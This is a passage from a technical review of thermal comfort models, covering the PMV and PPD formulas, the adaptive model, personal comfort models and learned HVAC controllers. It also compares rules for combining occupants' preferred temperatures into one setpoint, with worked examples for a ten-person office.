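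The formula was most accurate when it predicted "neutral", and even then it was right only 43% of the time. It was right 7% of the time when it predicted "cold" and 11% when it predicted "cool". A random pick from the seven answers would be right 14% of the time. More than half the people it predicted would feel cool or cold actually felt neutral or warmer.

Cheung and colleagues then tried predicting votes from air temperature alone. They matched 35% of votes with cut-offs between the seven answers set by judgement, and 43% with cut-offs fitted by machine learning to maximise accuracy. However, the fitted rule predicts "neutral" everywhere from 18 to 30 °C, and about 42% of the votes in the database are neutral, so always predicting "neutral" would be almost as accurate. A simpler formula can therefore beat PMV on this measure without helping a controller choose between 21 and 25 °C.

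Comparing PMV with individual votes also counts variation between people as prediction error, because Fanger designed PMV to predict the average vote of a large group. In ISO's table of chamber results, only 55% of people vote neutral when the average vote is neutral, so a perfect prediction of the average would still be wrong for the other 45%.

To test the averages, Cheung and colleagues grouped the votes by predicted category and took the mean of each group. The results followed this line:

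observed mean vote = 0.41 × PMV + 0.16

If PMV predicted the average vote perfectly, the line would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, instead of 0.41 and 0.16. Where PMV is +2 ("warm"), the line gives an average vote of about +1 ("slightly warm"). Where PMV is −2 ("cool"), it gives about −0.7. Averaging removes most of the variation between individuals, so that variation can't explain the difference between PMV and the average vote.

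The mean error across these groups was 1.06 points, no lower than for individuals. Most of the error comes from extreme predictions. The line differs from PMV by about 0.2 points when PMV predicts neutral and by about 1.9 when it predicts cold. A controller that keeps a room near neutral would rarely face the largest errors, but they would occur on the days when people most need it to respond correctly.

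Fanger's equation may not be the only cause of the difference. Field researchers have to estimate clothing and activity, and random errors in those estimates would make the line flatter even if the equation were correct. Cheung and colleagues could not separate the two causes, but they argue that a formula has doubtful practical use if trained researchers can't measure its inputs well enough. People in real buildings can also open a window or take off a jumper, and the adaptive model, explained in the next section, is meant to allow for this.

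Some overestimation was already present in the laboratory. Rohles tested 1,600 students across a wider range of temperatures than Nevins had used. Judging from the results Roelofsen and colleagues give, the students' average vote rose by about 0.27 points per degree, while PMV rises by about 0.36. When Roelofsen and colleagues refitted the equation to Rohles's data, its average error in those experiments fell from 0.46 points to 0.12. They recommend that ISO consider the new version, but did not test it on votes from occupied buildings.

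PMV matched 35% of votes in air-conditioned buildings and 34% in naturally ventilated ones. It matched only 25% in homes, possibly because people have more ways to make themselves comfortable there.

These errors carry over to PPD. Where PMV predicted neutral conditions, PPD would be about 5%, but Cheung and colleagues found that about a quarter of votes rated the conditions unacceptable. PPD overstated the share of unacceptable votes by 53 percentage points where PMV predicted cool and by 72 where it predicted cold. The formula did much better when they replaced PMV with the sensations people had reported. Between "slightly cool" and "slightly warm", its predictions were then within 8 percentage points of the observed share, and they concluded that PMV causes most of the error. This agreement should be interpreted with some caution because Fanger's definition counts nobody who votes neutral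 as dissatisfied.

### Using PMV only near neutral

ASHRAE's Standard 55 calculates PMV slightly differently from ISO 7730, mainly when the air is moving. Tartarini and Schiavon (2025) compared the two versions on the same database in *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models*. Each version predicted the right sensation about a third of the time. For "warm", "hot" and "cold", neither was right more than 5% of the time. ASHRAE's version is more complicated and had a larger bias, especially at air speeds of 0.2 m/s or more, so Tartarini and Schiavon suggest that researchers use ISO's.

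They advise using either version only when PMV is between −0.5 and +0.5, to judge whether a large group would find a room neutral. Outside that range, PMV shows which side of neutral people are on but can't reliably distinguish "slightly warm" from "hot". A controller whose penalty grows as PMV goes from 1 to 2 may therefore use a lot of energy on a difference that the occupants barely notice. A reward based on PPD has the same problem, because PPD rises from 26% to 77% over that interval.

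The standards also don't define a large group. Tartarini and Schiavon ask whether anyone should use PMV for a room with one occupant, and call for both standards to set a minimum number of occupants. Without a minimum, the designer of the ten-person office can't tell whether the formula is meant to apply there.

Tartarini and Schiavon also question the usual practice of counting "slightly warm" and "slightly cool" as comfortable. In the database, 68% of people who felt slightly warm wanted to be cooler, and 54% of those who felt slightly cool wanted to be warmer. They recommend using the preference question instead.

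### Tighter categories and satisfaction

If PPD were accurate, a building in category A would have noticeably fewer dissatisfied people than one in category C. Li and colleagues checked this by taking all the votes in the database that were cast in conditions meeting each category. The database has no direct question on satisfaction, so they used four substitute measures.

| Answer counted as satisfied | Category A | Category B | Category C |
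|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions are acceptable | 77.7% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Sensation from −1 to +1 | 79.0% | 78.6% | 78.2% |
| No change wanted | 53.3% | 53.3% | 52.8% |
| Comfortable | 81.4% | 80.8% | 80.6% |

The standard's PPD limits imply a difference of 9 percentage points between A and C. The largest difference in the table is 0.9, and Li and colleagues found no significant difference on any of the four measures. Dissatisfaction did not fall much below 20% at any PMV, whereas the formula predicts 5% at neutral.

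Every vote in category A also counts in B and C, which makes the differences between categories look smaller than they are. Without this overlap, acceptability is about 77.7% for A, 76.9% for votes that met B but not A, and 74.7% for votes that met only C. This decline of about 3 points may have causes other than the category, because the votes came from different people in different buildings.

Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary sensors are often too imprecise to tell the categories apart. A controller that holds a room within category A may therefore be using energy to respond to measurement errors.

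They argue for wider temperature limits, but how wide depends on the method. At least 80% of people rated the temperature acceptable only at 23 and 24 °C in offices, but from 16 to 31 °C in homes. Their preferred method starts from the temperatures at which individual people said they felt neutral, and gives ranges 7.4 to 12.2 K wide, compared with 2 to 6 K in the standards. These ranges are wide partly because people differ, so a controller that saves energy by staying at the lower end would leave some of the people whose votes widened the range cold.

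## Adjusting the prediction for context and for the individual

PMV is the same for an office in Singapore and one in Michigan if the six inputs match. The people in those offices may still find different temperatures comfortable, so some researchers adjust the prediction for the climate and the type of building. Others fit a separate model to each occupant.

### The adaptive model

The adaptive model predicts a comfortable indoor temperature from the weather outside. *Developing an adaptive model of thermal comfort and preference* (1998) describes the ASHRAE-funded project that produced it. De Dear and Brager asked researchers around the world for raw data from field studies. They accepted only studies whose measurements came close to laboratory quality and which recorded indoor and outdoor conditions at the same time as each person's answers. They collected about 21,000 sets of answers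 from 160 buildings on four continents.

They separated buildings with central HVAC from naturally ventilated ones, which had no air conditioning and where the occupants opened the windows themselves. For each building they estimated the indoor temperature that people found most comfortable, then compared it with the average outdoor temperature during the survey. They left out 20 buildings where the sample was too small or the indoor temperature too steady for a reliable estimate. For naturally ventilated buildings, de Dear and Brager (2002), in *Thermal comfort in naturally ventilated buildings*, give this line:

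*T* = 0.31 × *T*ₒ + 17.8

*T* is the comfortable indoor temperature and *T*ₒ is the mean outdoor temperature, both in °C. *T* is 24.0 °C when *T*ₒ is 20 °C, and 20.9 °C when *T*ₒ is 10 °C.

Temperatures within 3.5 K of this line should be acceptable to 80% of people, and those within 2.5 K to 90%. When it is 20 °C outside, the 80% range runs from 20.5 to 27.5 °C.

De Dear and Brager took these percentages from Fanger's PPD curve, because only a few of the studies had asked people what was acceptable and the answers showed no statistically significant pattern. The curve gives 10% dissatisfied when the average vote is 0.5 points from neutral and 20% when it is 0.85 points away. For each building, they calculated how far the temperature could move before the average vote reached those limits, then averaged the results. The adaptive bands therefore depend on the same curve that fitted field data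 poorly in the previous section.

The widths are also slightly odd. De Dear and Brager fitted a straight line to the votes in each building, so if they averaged the same buildings for both bands, the 80% band should be 1.7 times as wide as the 90% band, which is 8.5 K in total rather than 7 K. A designer who uses the 80% band as a constraint shouldn't assume that 80% of the occupants will be satisfied.

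### Where standards allow it

ASHRAE adopted the adaptive model in 2004, according to Arens, Heinzerling and colleagues (2020), in *Advances to ASHRAE Standard 55 to encourage more effective building practice*. The committee restricted it heavily. In the version that de Dear and Brager describe, a designer can use it only if:

- the occupants control the temperature mainly by opening and closing windows
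- the space has no mechanical cooling, and any heating is off
- people are doing near-sedentary work and can change their clothing freely
- the mean outdoor temperature is between 10 and 33 °C

The last limit causes a sudden drop in the allowed indoor temperature. When the outdoor mean is 33 °C, the 80% band allows up to 31.5 °C indoors. If the outdoor mean rises any further, the designer has to go back to PMV, which allows only about 26 °C for people in summer clothing, and a building without cooling can't stay that cool in such weather.

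The European standard EN 16798 and the British CIBSE Guide A also suggest an adaptive approach for naturally ventilated buildings (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Evolution and performance analysis of adaptive thermal comfort models*). Yao and colleagues found that researchers in different countries rarely arrive at the same line relating comfortable indoor temperature to outdoor temperature, and that the line tends to be steeper in homes than in offices. Since 2013, Standard 55 has used the average outdoor temperature over recent days instead of the monthly mean, because people adjust within a week.

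None of this applies to the ten-person office, which has central heating and cooling. In buildings like that, de Dear and Brager found that PMV predicted the comfortable temperature well once they entered the occupants' actual clothing and the actual air speed. This is consistent with the finding that PMV matches only about a third of votes, because they compared averages for whole buildings, and a formula can predict a building's average correctly while being wrong about most of the people in it.

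### Why the comfortable temperature changes

Clothing explains part of the pattern because people dress for the weather. De Dear and Brager review earlier field studies that attribute up to half of the seasonal change in comfortable temperature to clothing. PMV accounts for this if the clothing value is right. But in the naturally ventilated buildings, clothing and air speed together accounted for only about half of the effect of climate.

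De Dear and Brager think expectation explains the rest. People who can open a window and experience a range of temperatures may come to expect variety and mind it less. One study they cite found that a person's sense of control over the temperature was among the strongest predictors of comfort in offices. But people with more control were also in different buildings and often different climates, so the field data can't isolate the effect of control.

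Fanger and his colleague Toftum proposed a different explanation: people in hot places work more slowly and so produce less heat. If researchers had overestimated metabolic rates by about 10%, PMV would be too high in warm buildings. De Dear and Brager tested this on typical conditions in a tropical office, at 26.7 °C, where PMV was +0.5 and the adaptive model predicted that people would be comfortable. To bring PMV to zero, they had to cut the metabolic rate from 1.3 to 1.05 met, or about 20%. By the same argument, office workers in cool places would have to produce about 1.6 met doing the same work, which de Dear and Brager considered implausible.

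Acclimatisation, a physical change in the body after long exposure to heat or cold, has less support. In climate chambers where each person controlled the temperature, Fanger found that winter swimmers, cold-store workers and long-term residents of the tropics all chose about the same temperature. De Dear found similar results with students in Singapore. After a heatwave in Connecticut, people preferred warmer conditions than before if they were exercising, but not if they were at rest.

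The field and chamber studies are hard to reconcile unless something about the building itself changes how people judge a temperature. When ASHRAE adopted the model, the causes were "largely hypothetical", according to Arens and colleagues, and many people then began to investigate them.

### When people come to prefer what the controller provides

De Dear and Brager suggest that people who spend all year in air conditioning come to expect cool, steady temperatures and become critical of small departures from them. If so, a controller partly creates the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Holding an office at 22 °C all year could make the occupants less tolerant of 24 °C, and 22 °C would then look like the right choice in a survey.

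Suppose that an occupant's preferred temperature moves 2% of the way towards the room temperature each day, a rate invented for this example. In the ten-person office at 22 °C, the person who prefers 25.5 °C would be cold for about six weeks, until their preference came within 1.5 K of the room temperature and they counted as satisfied. Over a year, ignoring this person would cause six weeks of discomfort and save energy all winter.

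A learned controller with the settings in the Brussels study would not plan for this, because those settings discount a reward six weeks away to practically nothing. But the designer could cause the same result by accident, by refitting the comfort band to new votes every few months. The band would then drift towards whatever temperature the controller has been providing. The votes alone would not show whether people had adapted or had given up asking for a change.

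There is also a financial reason to hope that people adapt, since Arens and colleagues report that each degree added to the upper temperature limit saves 5 to 10% of a building's HVAC energy. But the adaptive model doesn't show that people will adapt to a warmer setpoint, because it compares different people in different buildings rather than following the same people as their building changes. The people with the widest tolerance could also open their windows, so an automated system that takes away that control may remove one reason for their tolerance.

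A cautious designer could let the setpoint shift slightly with the outdoor temperature, survey the occupants about it every season, and keep a manual override. Keeping the first survey as a fixed reference would also help show later changes in preferences.

### Whose body the formula describes

Adjusting for climate still treats everyone in a building alike. In 2015, Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt questioned whether PMV describes women properly. *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand* reported a lower metabolic rate in 16 women doing sedentary work. If a person produces less heat than the designer assumes, PMV will be too high and the room will feel cooler than predicted. In the ten-person office at 22 °C, reducing the metabolic rate by 10% lowers PMV from about +0.1 to −0.1.

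ASHRAE rejected the criticism in a reply published in the trade magazine Building Design + Construction. Bjarne Olesen, a former chair of the Standard 55 committee, pointed out that the original experiments had more than 1,000 subjects, with equal numbers of men and women. When they wore the same clothes and did the same sedentary work, men and women preferred the same temperature. The recommended temperatures would therefore stay the same even if women's metabolic rates were lower. He also objected that 16 women were too few and that the researchers should have tested 16 men as well.

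Olesen's main argument is strong for sedentary work. The standard's temperatures come from people's votes, so a lower metabolic rate among the women would already have affected the results. His request for a comparison group of men is less convincing. Researchers need one to show a difference between the sexes, but not to show that women's metabolic rates are below the value a standard assumes. The experiments were also less balanced than his summary implies, since Fanger seems to have used only the men's results at one activity level.

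Olesen attributes the difference between men and women in real offices to clothing. In summer, he argues, women dress for the weather while many men still wear suits, so a thermostat set for the men leaves the women cold. De Dear and Brager also note that women's office clothing varies more with the season, and they cite an Australian study in which corporate dress codes overrode comfort. Clothing may well be the larger cause. Whichever explanation is right, a woman in a summer dress is cold at 21 °C, and a controller that assumes one clothing value for everybody will not predict that.

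### Overcooled offices

In *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort*, the survey of American offices described earlier, nearly two-thirds of the people dissatisfied with the temperature were women. Uncomfortable people were more likely to be cold than hot, even in summer. The study concludes that air conditioning often overcools offices, making them colder than people want.

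Why this happens is unclear. PsyPost's *More women than men feel uncomfortably cold at the office* reports two possible causes that the researchers suggest, which are that managers set thermostats to suit men and that HVAC systems are often badly configured. *Baby it's cold inside, especially for women in offices* (2021), a summary from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes raising summer setpoints and giving fans to people who feel warm, which could both improve comfort and save energy.

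The ten-person office shows why this can work. Any setpoint from 21.5 to 23.0 °C satisfies the same eight people, so raising it from 22 to 23 °C in summer uses less cooling without making anyone else dissatisfied. The two cold occupants are still dissatisfied, but the room is now 1.0 and 1.5 K below their acceptable ranges instead of 2.0 and 2.5 K. A measure that only counts satisfied people would not show this improvement.

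### Models of one person

A designer can't infer what a particular woman wants from the fact that women are more often cold. A personal comfort model predicts one person's response from that person's own votes, behaviour or body signals. In *Data-Enabled Optimization of Building Operations*, Zhang (2024) trained models on how people used their personal heating and cooling devices, which reduces the need to ask them questions.

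A single vote is rarely enough to estimate someone's comfortable temperature. Yao and colleagues describe a common shortcut, which assumes that a person's sensation changes by half a point per degree. If a person feels slightly warm (+1) at 28 °C, the estimate is 26 °C. But a later analysis of over 11,500 records found that this sensitivity varied from 0.174 to 0.568 points per degree, so the same vote could give an estimate anywhere from about 22.3 to 26.2 °C.

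With more data, personal models do better than PMV. *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues, 2019) summarises the earlier results. In one study of 33 people over about three months, personal models were right 70.1% of the time and PMV 56.1%. PMV does better here than in the ASHRAE database, probably because there were three possible answers instead of seven. Each personal model needed at least 19 votes. Another study concluded that a person's profile stabilises only after more than 90 votes. The Genie study suggests that few people will give that many without prompting.

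### Finding a preferred temperature in five to ten votes

Awalgaonkar and colleagues reduced the number of votes by choosing carefully which temperatures to ask about. They assume that each person has a utility function, *u*(*x*), a curve that shows how much they like each temperature *x*. They also assume that the curve has a single peak, so the person likes the room less and less as it moves away from one best temperature. The method then works as follows:

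1. Hold the room at one temperature for 30 minutes and ask the person whether they would prefer it warmer, would prefer it cooler, or are satisfied. Record the answer, *y*, as +1, −1 or 0.

2. Treat the answer as information about the slope of the curve, *u*′(*x*). Someone who wants the room warmer is to the left of their peak, where the curve is still rising. The researchers had considered asking people to compare two temperatures, but the room took so long to change that people were likely to forget the first one.

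3. Start with a wide range of possible curves. The method uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves in which nearby temperatures have similar values. To keep only curves with one peak, it requires the slope to change from positive to negative just once, checking this every half degree from 20 to 28 °C.

4. Update the probability of each curve using Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer is proportional to Φ(*y* × *u*′(*x*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. If the person wants the room warmer, curves that rise steeply at that temperature become more likely and curves that fall become less likely.

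5. Draw 3,000 curves from the updated distribution and note where each one peaks. The spread of the peaks shows how uncertain the estimate is.

6. Choose the next temperature, within 3 °C of the present one, that offers the largest expected improvement on the best found so far. This favours temperatures that the person will probably like, and ones about which little is known.

7. Stop when the temperature has settled, the person has been satisfied twice in a row and little further improvement is likely, or after ten questions.

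The researchers tried this method with three men and three women in private offices in Indiana in October 2018. The first person wanted to be warmer at 21 and 23.5 °C, cooler at 26 and 24.5 °C, and was satisfied at 24 °C. From these five votes, the method estimated the person's preferred temperature at 24.0 °C, with a 95% probability that it lay between 23.4 and 24.7 °C.

Four of the six people had a fairly clear preference, which took five to eight votes to find. The other two used all ten votes and had no obvious peak. One of them was satisfied at every temperature tried from 21 to 23 °C, and the method's estimate ranged from 20.2 to 23.4 °C. The single-peak assumption fits someone like this poorly. The full range of satisfactory temperatures would be more useful than a single best one, because the controller could choose whichever temperature in the range used the least energy.

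The published formula makes this harder to learn. When someone is satisfied, *y* is zero, and Φ(0) is one half for every curve, so the vote leaves the estimate unchanged. This person was satisfied in eight votes out of ten. The method inferred their range from the two requests for a change, at 20 and 23.5 °C, and the final range is almost exactly the gap between those temperatures.

People were not entirely consistent. One person was satisfied at 22 °C on the first vote but later wanted to be warmer at 22.5 °C. A model based only on air temperature can't explain that, because it leaves out clothing, activity and the time of day. Awalgaonkar and colleagues suggest repeating the process each season, since preferences may change.

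Needing only five to ten votes instead of 90 is a large improvement, but the volunteers were young and each was alone in an office while researchers adjusted the temperature. In a shared office, the best temperature to test next for one person's model would often be uncomfortable for somebody else.

### Personal models inside a learned controller

A controller still needs a rule for acting on the predictions. Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, used reinforcement learning to find one. They took existing data from 14 people who had worn sensors during everyday life and reported whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or neither. They trained a separate model for each person on heart rate, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, the temperature near the body and the weather.

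Accuracy ranged from 39% to 93% between people, but the highest figures are misleading. For the person with 93%, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was zero. That person probably wanted no change nearly all the time, so a model that always predicted "no change" would have done about as well.

At the control stage, the people were simulated. The controller chose an action, *a*, from −5 (much cooler) to +5 (much warmer), and the personal model estimated how the person would respond. There was no real room or heating system, and the data didn't even include indoor air temperature. The reward was

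*R* = *w*₁*p* − *w*₂|*a*| − *w*₃*s* − *w*₄*E*

where *p* is the model's probability that the person would want no further change, *s* is 1 if the action differs from the previous one and 0 otherwise, and *E* is a rough estimate of energy use. The four weights set how much each part counts.

Ihianle and colleagues compared three learning methods. A contextual bandit, which considers only the immediate reward, reached an average *p* of about 0.70. Q-learning, which also considers future rewards, reached about 0.67, and a version of it that uses a neural network reached about 0.68. The personal models produced both the reward and these scores, so an error in a model would make a bad action look good in both.

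Comparing the actions with people's actual votes is more informative. Q-learning matched 69% of the votes, the most of the three methods. But it chose "no change" about 98% of the time, and its kappa was slightly below zero. When the researchers weighted the three answers equally, its accuracy was 33%, no better than guessing. The neural network matched fewer votes overall, 44% at best, but did better when people wanted a change.

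Training a separate model for each person doesn't guarantee that a controller will respond to that person. If someone is comfortable most of the time, a controller can score well by never acting, even when they are cold.

### Choosing among the three

| Method | Data needed | Personal records | When someone joins or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMV | Room measurements, with clothing and activity usually assumed | None | Nothing changes |
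| Adaptive model | Recent outdoor temperatures | None | Nothing changes |
| Personal models | Votes, behaviour or body signals from each person | An identifiable history for each person | Each newcomer needs a model |

PMV suits a new building that has no occupants to ask, or one where people come and go too quickly to be worth modelling. The designer should use it only to find conditions near neutral. The adaptive model is better where people open their own windows and there is no mechanical cooling. It needs the least data of the three, but it can't account for an individual who gets cold easily.

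Other methods combine the first two. Yao and colleagues describe several that adjust PMV for the local climate or for people's expectations. One, aPMV, uses a coefficient that researchers estimate from local surveys. Published values range from −5.76 to 1.07, so a designer can't safely reuse a value from another building.

Personal models suit a stable group of people who have agreed to take part. Votes are the least intrusive data to collect. A record of when someone uses a heated chair also shows when they are at their desk, and heart rate can reveal things about their health that an employer has no reason to know. People should be able to stop sharing their data without being left in a colder room. For newcomers, Zhang combines models trained on groups of other people, which gives the controller a starting model before it has any data from them.

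In the ten-person office, the designer could start with PMV, then ask each person for a preference vote at several temperatures over a few weeks. These votes would be enough to identify the two people who are cold at 22 °C, without body sensors. Arens and colleagues argue that tight control of the room temperature can't resolve differences this large between people, and Standard 55 now gives credit for equipment that individuals control themselves. A heated chair qualifies if it can add 14 W of heat to the body, and a foot warmer if it can add 6 W. Heated chairs may help these two people more than a better prediction would. The designer can learn from the model that they need at least 24.0 and 24.5 °C, but the other eight still have to share the room.

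## Combining different people's preferences into one temperature

Suppose the designer of the ten-person office has collected enough votes to know which temperature each occupant prefers. The thermostat still has only one setpoint, and reasonable ways of combining the preferences can give setpoints more than 2 K apart.

### Five rules for the ten-person office

The occupants prefer 21.5, 22, 22, 22.5, 22.5, 22.5, 23, 23, 25.5 and 26 °C, and each is satisfied when the room temperature is within 1.5 K of their preference. The last column shows how far the room temperature is from the worst-off person's preference.

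| Rule | Temperature (°C) | Occupants satisfied | Worst distance (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the preferences | 23.05 | 7 | 2.95 |
| Median, the middle preference | 22.5 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Smallest worst distance | 23.75 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Most people satisfied | 21.5 to 23.0 | 8 | 3.0 to 4.5 |
| Equal numbers too cold and too hot | about 23.5 | 7 | 2.5 |

The last rule comes from Wang and colleagues, who consider it fair because neither side outnumbers the other, though they acknowledge it can leave people on both sides dissatisfied. No temperature in this office balances the two sides exactly. At 23.5 °C two people are too cold and one is too hot, and just above that three are too hot. A controller that heats when more people are too cold than too hot, and cools when the reverse is true, would keep the temperature around 23.5 °C.

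The mean satisfies seven people, one fewer than the median, but only because 23.05 °C is 0.05 K too warm for the occupant who prefers 21.5 °C. No office thermostat is that precise, so the difference means little here.

Minimising the worst distance makes the room 1.25 K warmer than the median does. The two cold occupants are less cold, but the room is still 0.25 and 0.75 K below the lowest temperatures they accept, so nobody who was dissatisfied becomes satisfied. The three people who like the room coolest also become too warm.

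The office meets the 80% target in comfort standards only between 21.5 and 23.0 °C, because any temperature warm enough for either of the two cold occupants is too warm for the three people who like the room coolest. A headcount constraint, which requires a set share of occupants to be satisfied, whoever they are, would therefore always leave the same two people dissatisfied. If the controller picks the cheapest temperature in that range in winter, it will hold the room at 21.5 °C, which is 4 K below the temperature one of them prefers and 4.5 K below the other's preference.

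### Arguments for adding up and for protecting the worst-off

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued for adding up everyone's well-being. He asked what a person would choose for a group if they had an equal chance of being any of its members. That person would want the highest average well-being, which for a fixed group is the same as the highest total.

To apply this to a room, the designer has to know how quickly discomfort grows as the temperature moves away from someone's preference. Let *T* be the room temperature and *t*ᵢ the preference of occupant *i*, and choose *T* to minimise

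|*T* − *t*₁|^*k* + |*T* − *t*₂|^*k* + … + |*T* − *t*₁₀|^*k*

If discomfort grows in proportion to distance (*k* = 1), the best temperature is the median. If it grows with the square of distance (*k* = 2), the best temperature is the mean. As *k* increases beyond 2, the best temperature approaches 23.75 °C, which minimises the largest distance for any one person. If discomfort is zero within 1.5 K and a fixed amount beyond it, the sum is proportional to the number of dissatisfied people, so the best temperature is the one that satisfies the most people. Harsanyi's argument is therefore compatible with several of the rules in the table. In Fanger's formula, PPD rises roughly with the square of PMV near neutral, which would favour the mean, but the formula fits votes from real buildings poorly.

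The philosopher John Rawls argued against adding up in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought that people who did not know their place in a society would protect themselves against the worst place in it, so they would judge inequalities by how they affect the worst-off. He was writing about rights, income and opportunity, which matter much more than a slightly cold office, but the same reasoning supports minimising the worst distance. It is most convincing when the worst-off person can't leave or could be harmed, for instance because they are ill, and less convincing when a small gain for one person means large losses for many others. In the office, moving from the median to 23.75 °C reduces the worst distance from 3.5 to 2.25 K, but raises the total distance across all ten people from 9.5 to 15 K.

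Both arguments also require a way to compare discomfort between people. If discomfort is measured as distance in kelvins from a person's preferred temperature, being 2 K too cold counts as equally bad for a healthy 25-year-old and for someone with poor circulation. Korus-Du and colleagues warn that differences in health, income and gendered preferences can make seemingly neutral rules distribute comfort unequally. A designer could allow for this by assuming a narrower tolerance for someone whose health depends on warmth.

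### Exaggerated preferences

People who know the rule may try to exploit it. If the occupant who prefers 26 °C reports 30 °C instead, the mean rises from 23.05 to 23.45 °C. The median stays at 22.5 °C because both 26 and 30 °C are above it.

In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin proved that under a median rule, nobody can get a temperature they like better by lying about their preference, provided everyone has one best temperature and likes others less the further they are from it. He also showed that any rule with this protection that asks only for preferred temperatures and treats everyone alike is a median of some kind, sometimes with fixed extra votes added.

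Minimising the worst distance is the easiest rule to exploit, because it depends only on the two most extreme reports. The person who prefers 26 °C could get the 24.5 °C they need by reporting 27.5 °C. Under the mean, they would have to report 40.5 °C to get the same result.

The drawback of the median's resistance to exaggeration is that it also makes the median insensitive to real extreme needs. If the two cold occupants really did need 30 °C, perhaps because of an illness, the median would still be 22.5 °C.

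Even people who report honestly can be wrong about which temperature they prefer. *Thermovote* (Erickson and Cerpa, 2012) asked people which temperature they found comfortable, then compared their answers with the temperatures at which they were actually comfortable. The typical error was 3.8 °F (2.1 K), more than the 1.5 K tolerance in the ten-person office. It is therefore safer to estimate preferences from votes on the room's current temperature than to ask people for a number.

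Colleagues may also influence one another's stated preferences. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) tests a method for handling this influence on three simulated people with different clothing and activities. One person's stated view depends 60% on a colleague's preference and only 10% on their own. Private voting would be a simple precaution.

### Votes that set the temperature of real rooms

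Erickson and Cerpa went on to let votes control a building. All 39 people in an administrative office and a graduate laboratory took part, during winter. They cast thermal sensation votes on a phone or a website, and every ten minutes the controller did the following:

1. It averaged each person's latest vote. Anyone who had voted earlier that day but not in the last ten minutes counted as neutral.
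2. It used the PMV formula to find a temperature that would cancel the average. If the average vote was −1, it looked for the temperature with a PMV of +1.
3. It moved the setpoint accordingly, unless the room was still heading for the previous setpoint.

In the first week the building kept its usual setpoints, and 25% of the office's occupants were satisfied or somewhat satisfied. The share rose to 67% in the second week, when the controller followed a schedule calculated from the first week's votes, and to 100% after three weeks of live voting. In the laboratory, which used live voting for five months, the share rose from zero to 80%.

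Most of the office's improvement probably came from correcting setpoints that had left 76% of its occupants feeling slightly cool, cool or cold. Almost any rule based on their votes would have helped. The laboratory is a better test of disagreement, because 46% of people there had felt cool or cold while 54% felt warm or hot. After five months they still disagreed, with 38% feeling neutral according to the results table, or 53% according to the text. Erickson and Cerpa suggest that simply having some control makes people more satisfied. If so, the 80% is partly due to being able to vote, and it does not show that the mean is the best way to combine votes.

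They also found signs of exaggeration. In one part of the office, most people voted "cold" in the first week, but some voted "hot", possibly to cancel out the majority. A scale from −3 to +3 limits how far an exaggerated vote can shift the average. In a group of ten, someone who feels slightly cool but votes "cold" moves it by 0.2 points. A three-point scale would reduce the effect further, but the controller could no longer tell whether the majority was slightly cold or very cold.

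Erickson and Cerpa stored the votes without identifiers to protect privacy. At the end, 7% of the laboratory's occupants were somewhat dissatisfied, and we can't tell from the votes whether their colleagues had outvoted them every day.

### Three ways to combine PMVs

Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort*, also used real people, but combined predictions instead of votes. Cameras estimated each person's clothing and activity. Sensors around the room allowed the researchers to estimate the temperature where each person was, so the controller could calculate a separate PMV for everyone. It then combined them in one of three ways:

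- the median
- a weighted mean, in which any PMV beyond −1 or +1 has a weight equal to its square, and the rest have a weight of 1
- the median plus the average distance of the individual PMVs from the median

Adding the average distance always makes the group appear warmer than its median. Kim and colleagues included this shift because people in winter often feel comfortable at a PMV slightly below zero.

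The choice of how to combine preferences can determine whether the controller heats or cools the room. In one scenario, the four participants had average PMVs of −1.13, 0.05, −0.07 and −1.88 after the room had been heated at a setting of 23 °C. Their median is −0.60, their weighted mean is −1.19, and the median plus the average distance is +0.15. A controller aiming for a PMV of zero would heat the room under the median, heat it more under the weighted mean, and cool it slightly under the median plus distance.

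Two men and two women in their twenties took part in January 2025, in a Seoul laboratory furnished as a home. The 12 runs tested each rule once with each of four combinations of clothing and activity. The controller adjusted the temperature twice in each 40-minute run, and the participants voted every two minutes.

| Rule | Neutral votes | Votes from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 59.8% | 91.1% |
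| Weighted mean | 56.1% | 86.5% |
| Median plus average distance | 52.8% | 98.3% |

The median ranks first if only neutral votes count as comfortable, and the median plus distance ranks first if "slightly cool" (−1) and "slightly warm" (+1) count too. But these differences may have little to do with the rules. In one scenario all three rules gave the same setpoint, 26 °C, yet the share of neutral votes still ranged from 54.5% to 61.4%, and the share of votes from −1 to +1 ranged from 86.4% to 100%. Those gaps are about as large as the differences between rules in the table.

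In the scenario above, the weighted mean raised the coldest participant's PMV from −1.7 to −0.9. It also brought the room to 26.8 °C, and only 30% of the votes were neutral, compared with 67.5% under the median.

### Taking turns

A controller can choose different temperatures on different days. In the ten-person office, it could alternate daily between 22.5 °C and 24.5 °C.

| Preferred temperature (°C) | Number of occupants | Days satisfied, always 22.5 °C | Days satisfied, alternating |
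|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 22 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 22.5 | 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 23 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 25.5 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 26 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Average of all ten | | 80% | 60% |

Everyone is now satisfied at least half the time, so the office meets a per-person floor of 50%. No schedule can meet a higher floor, because the occupants who prefer 21.5 and 26 °C are never satisfied at the same moment. The shares of time each is satisfied can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them must be 50% or less.

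This lowers average satisfaction from 80% to 60%. The designer can also choose something in between. If the room is at 24.5 °C for a fraction *f* of the time, up to one half, the floor is *f* and the average is 80% − 40% × *f*. For example, one warm day in a five-day week gives a floor of 20% and an average of 72%.

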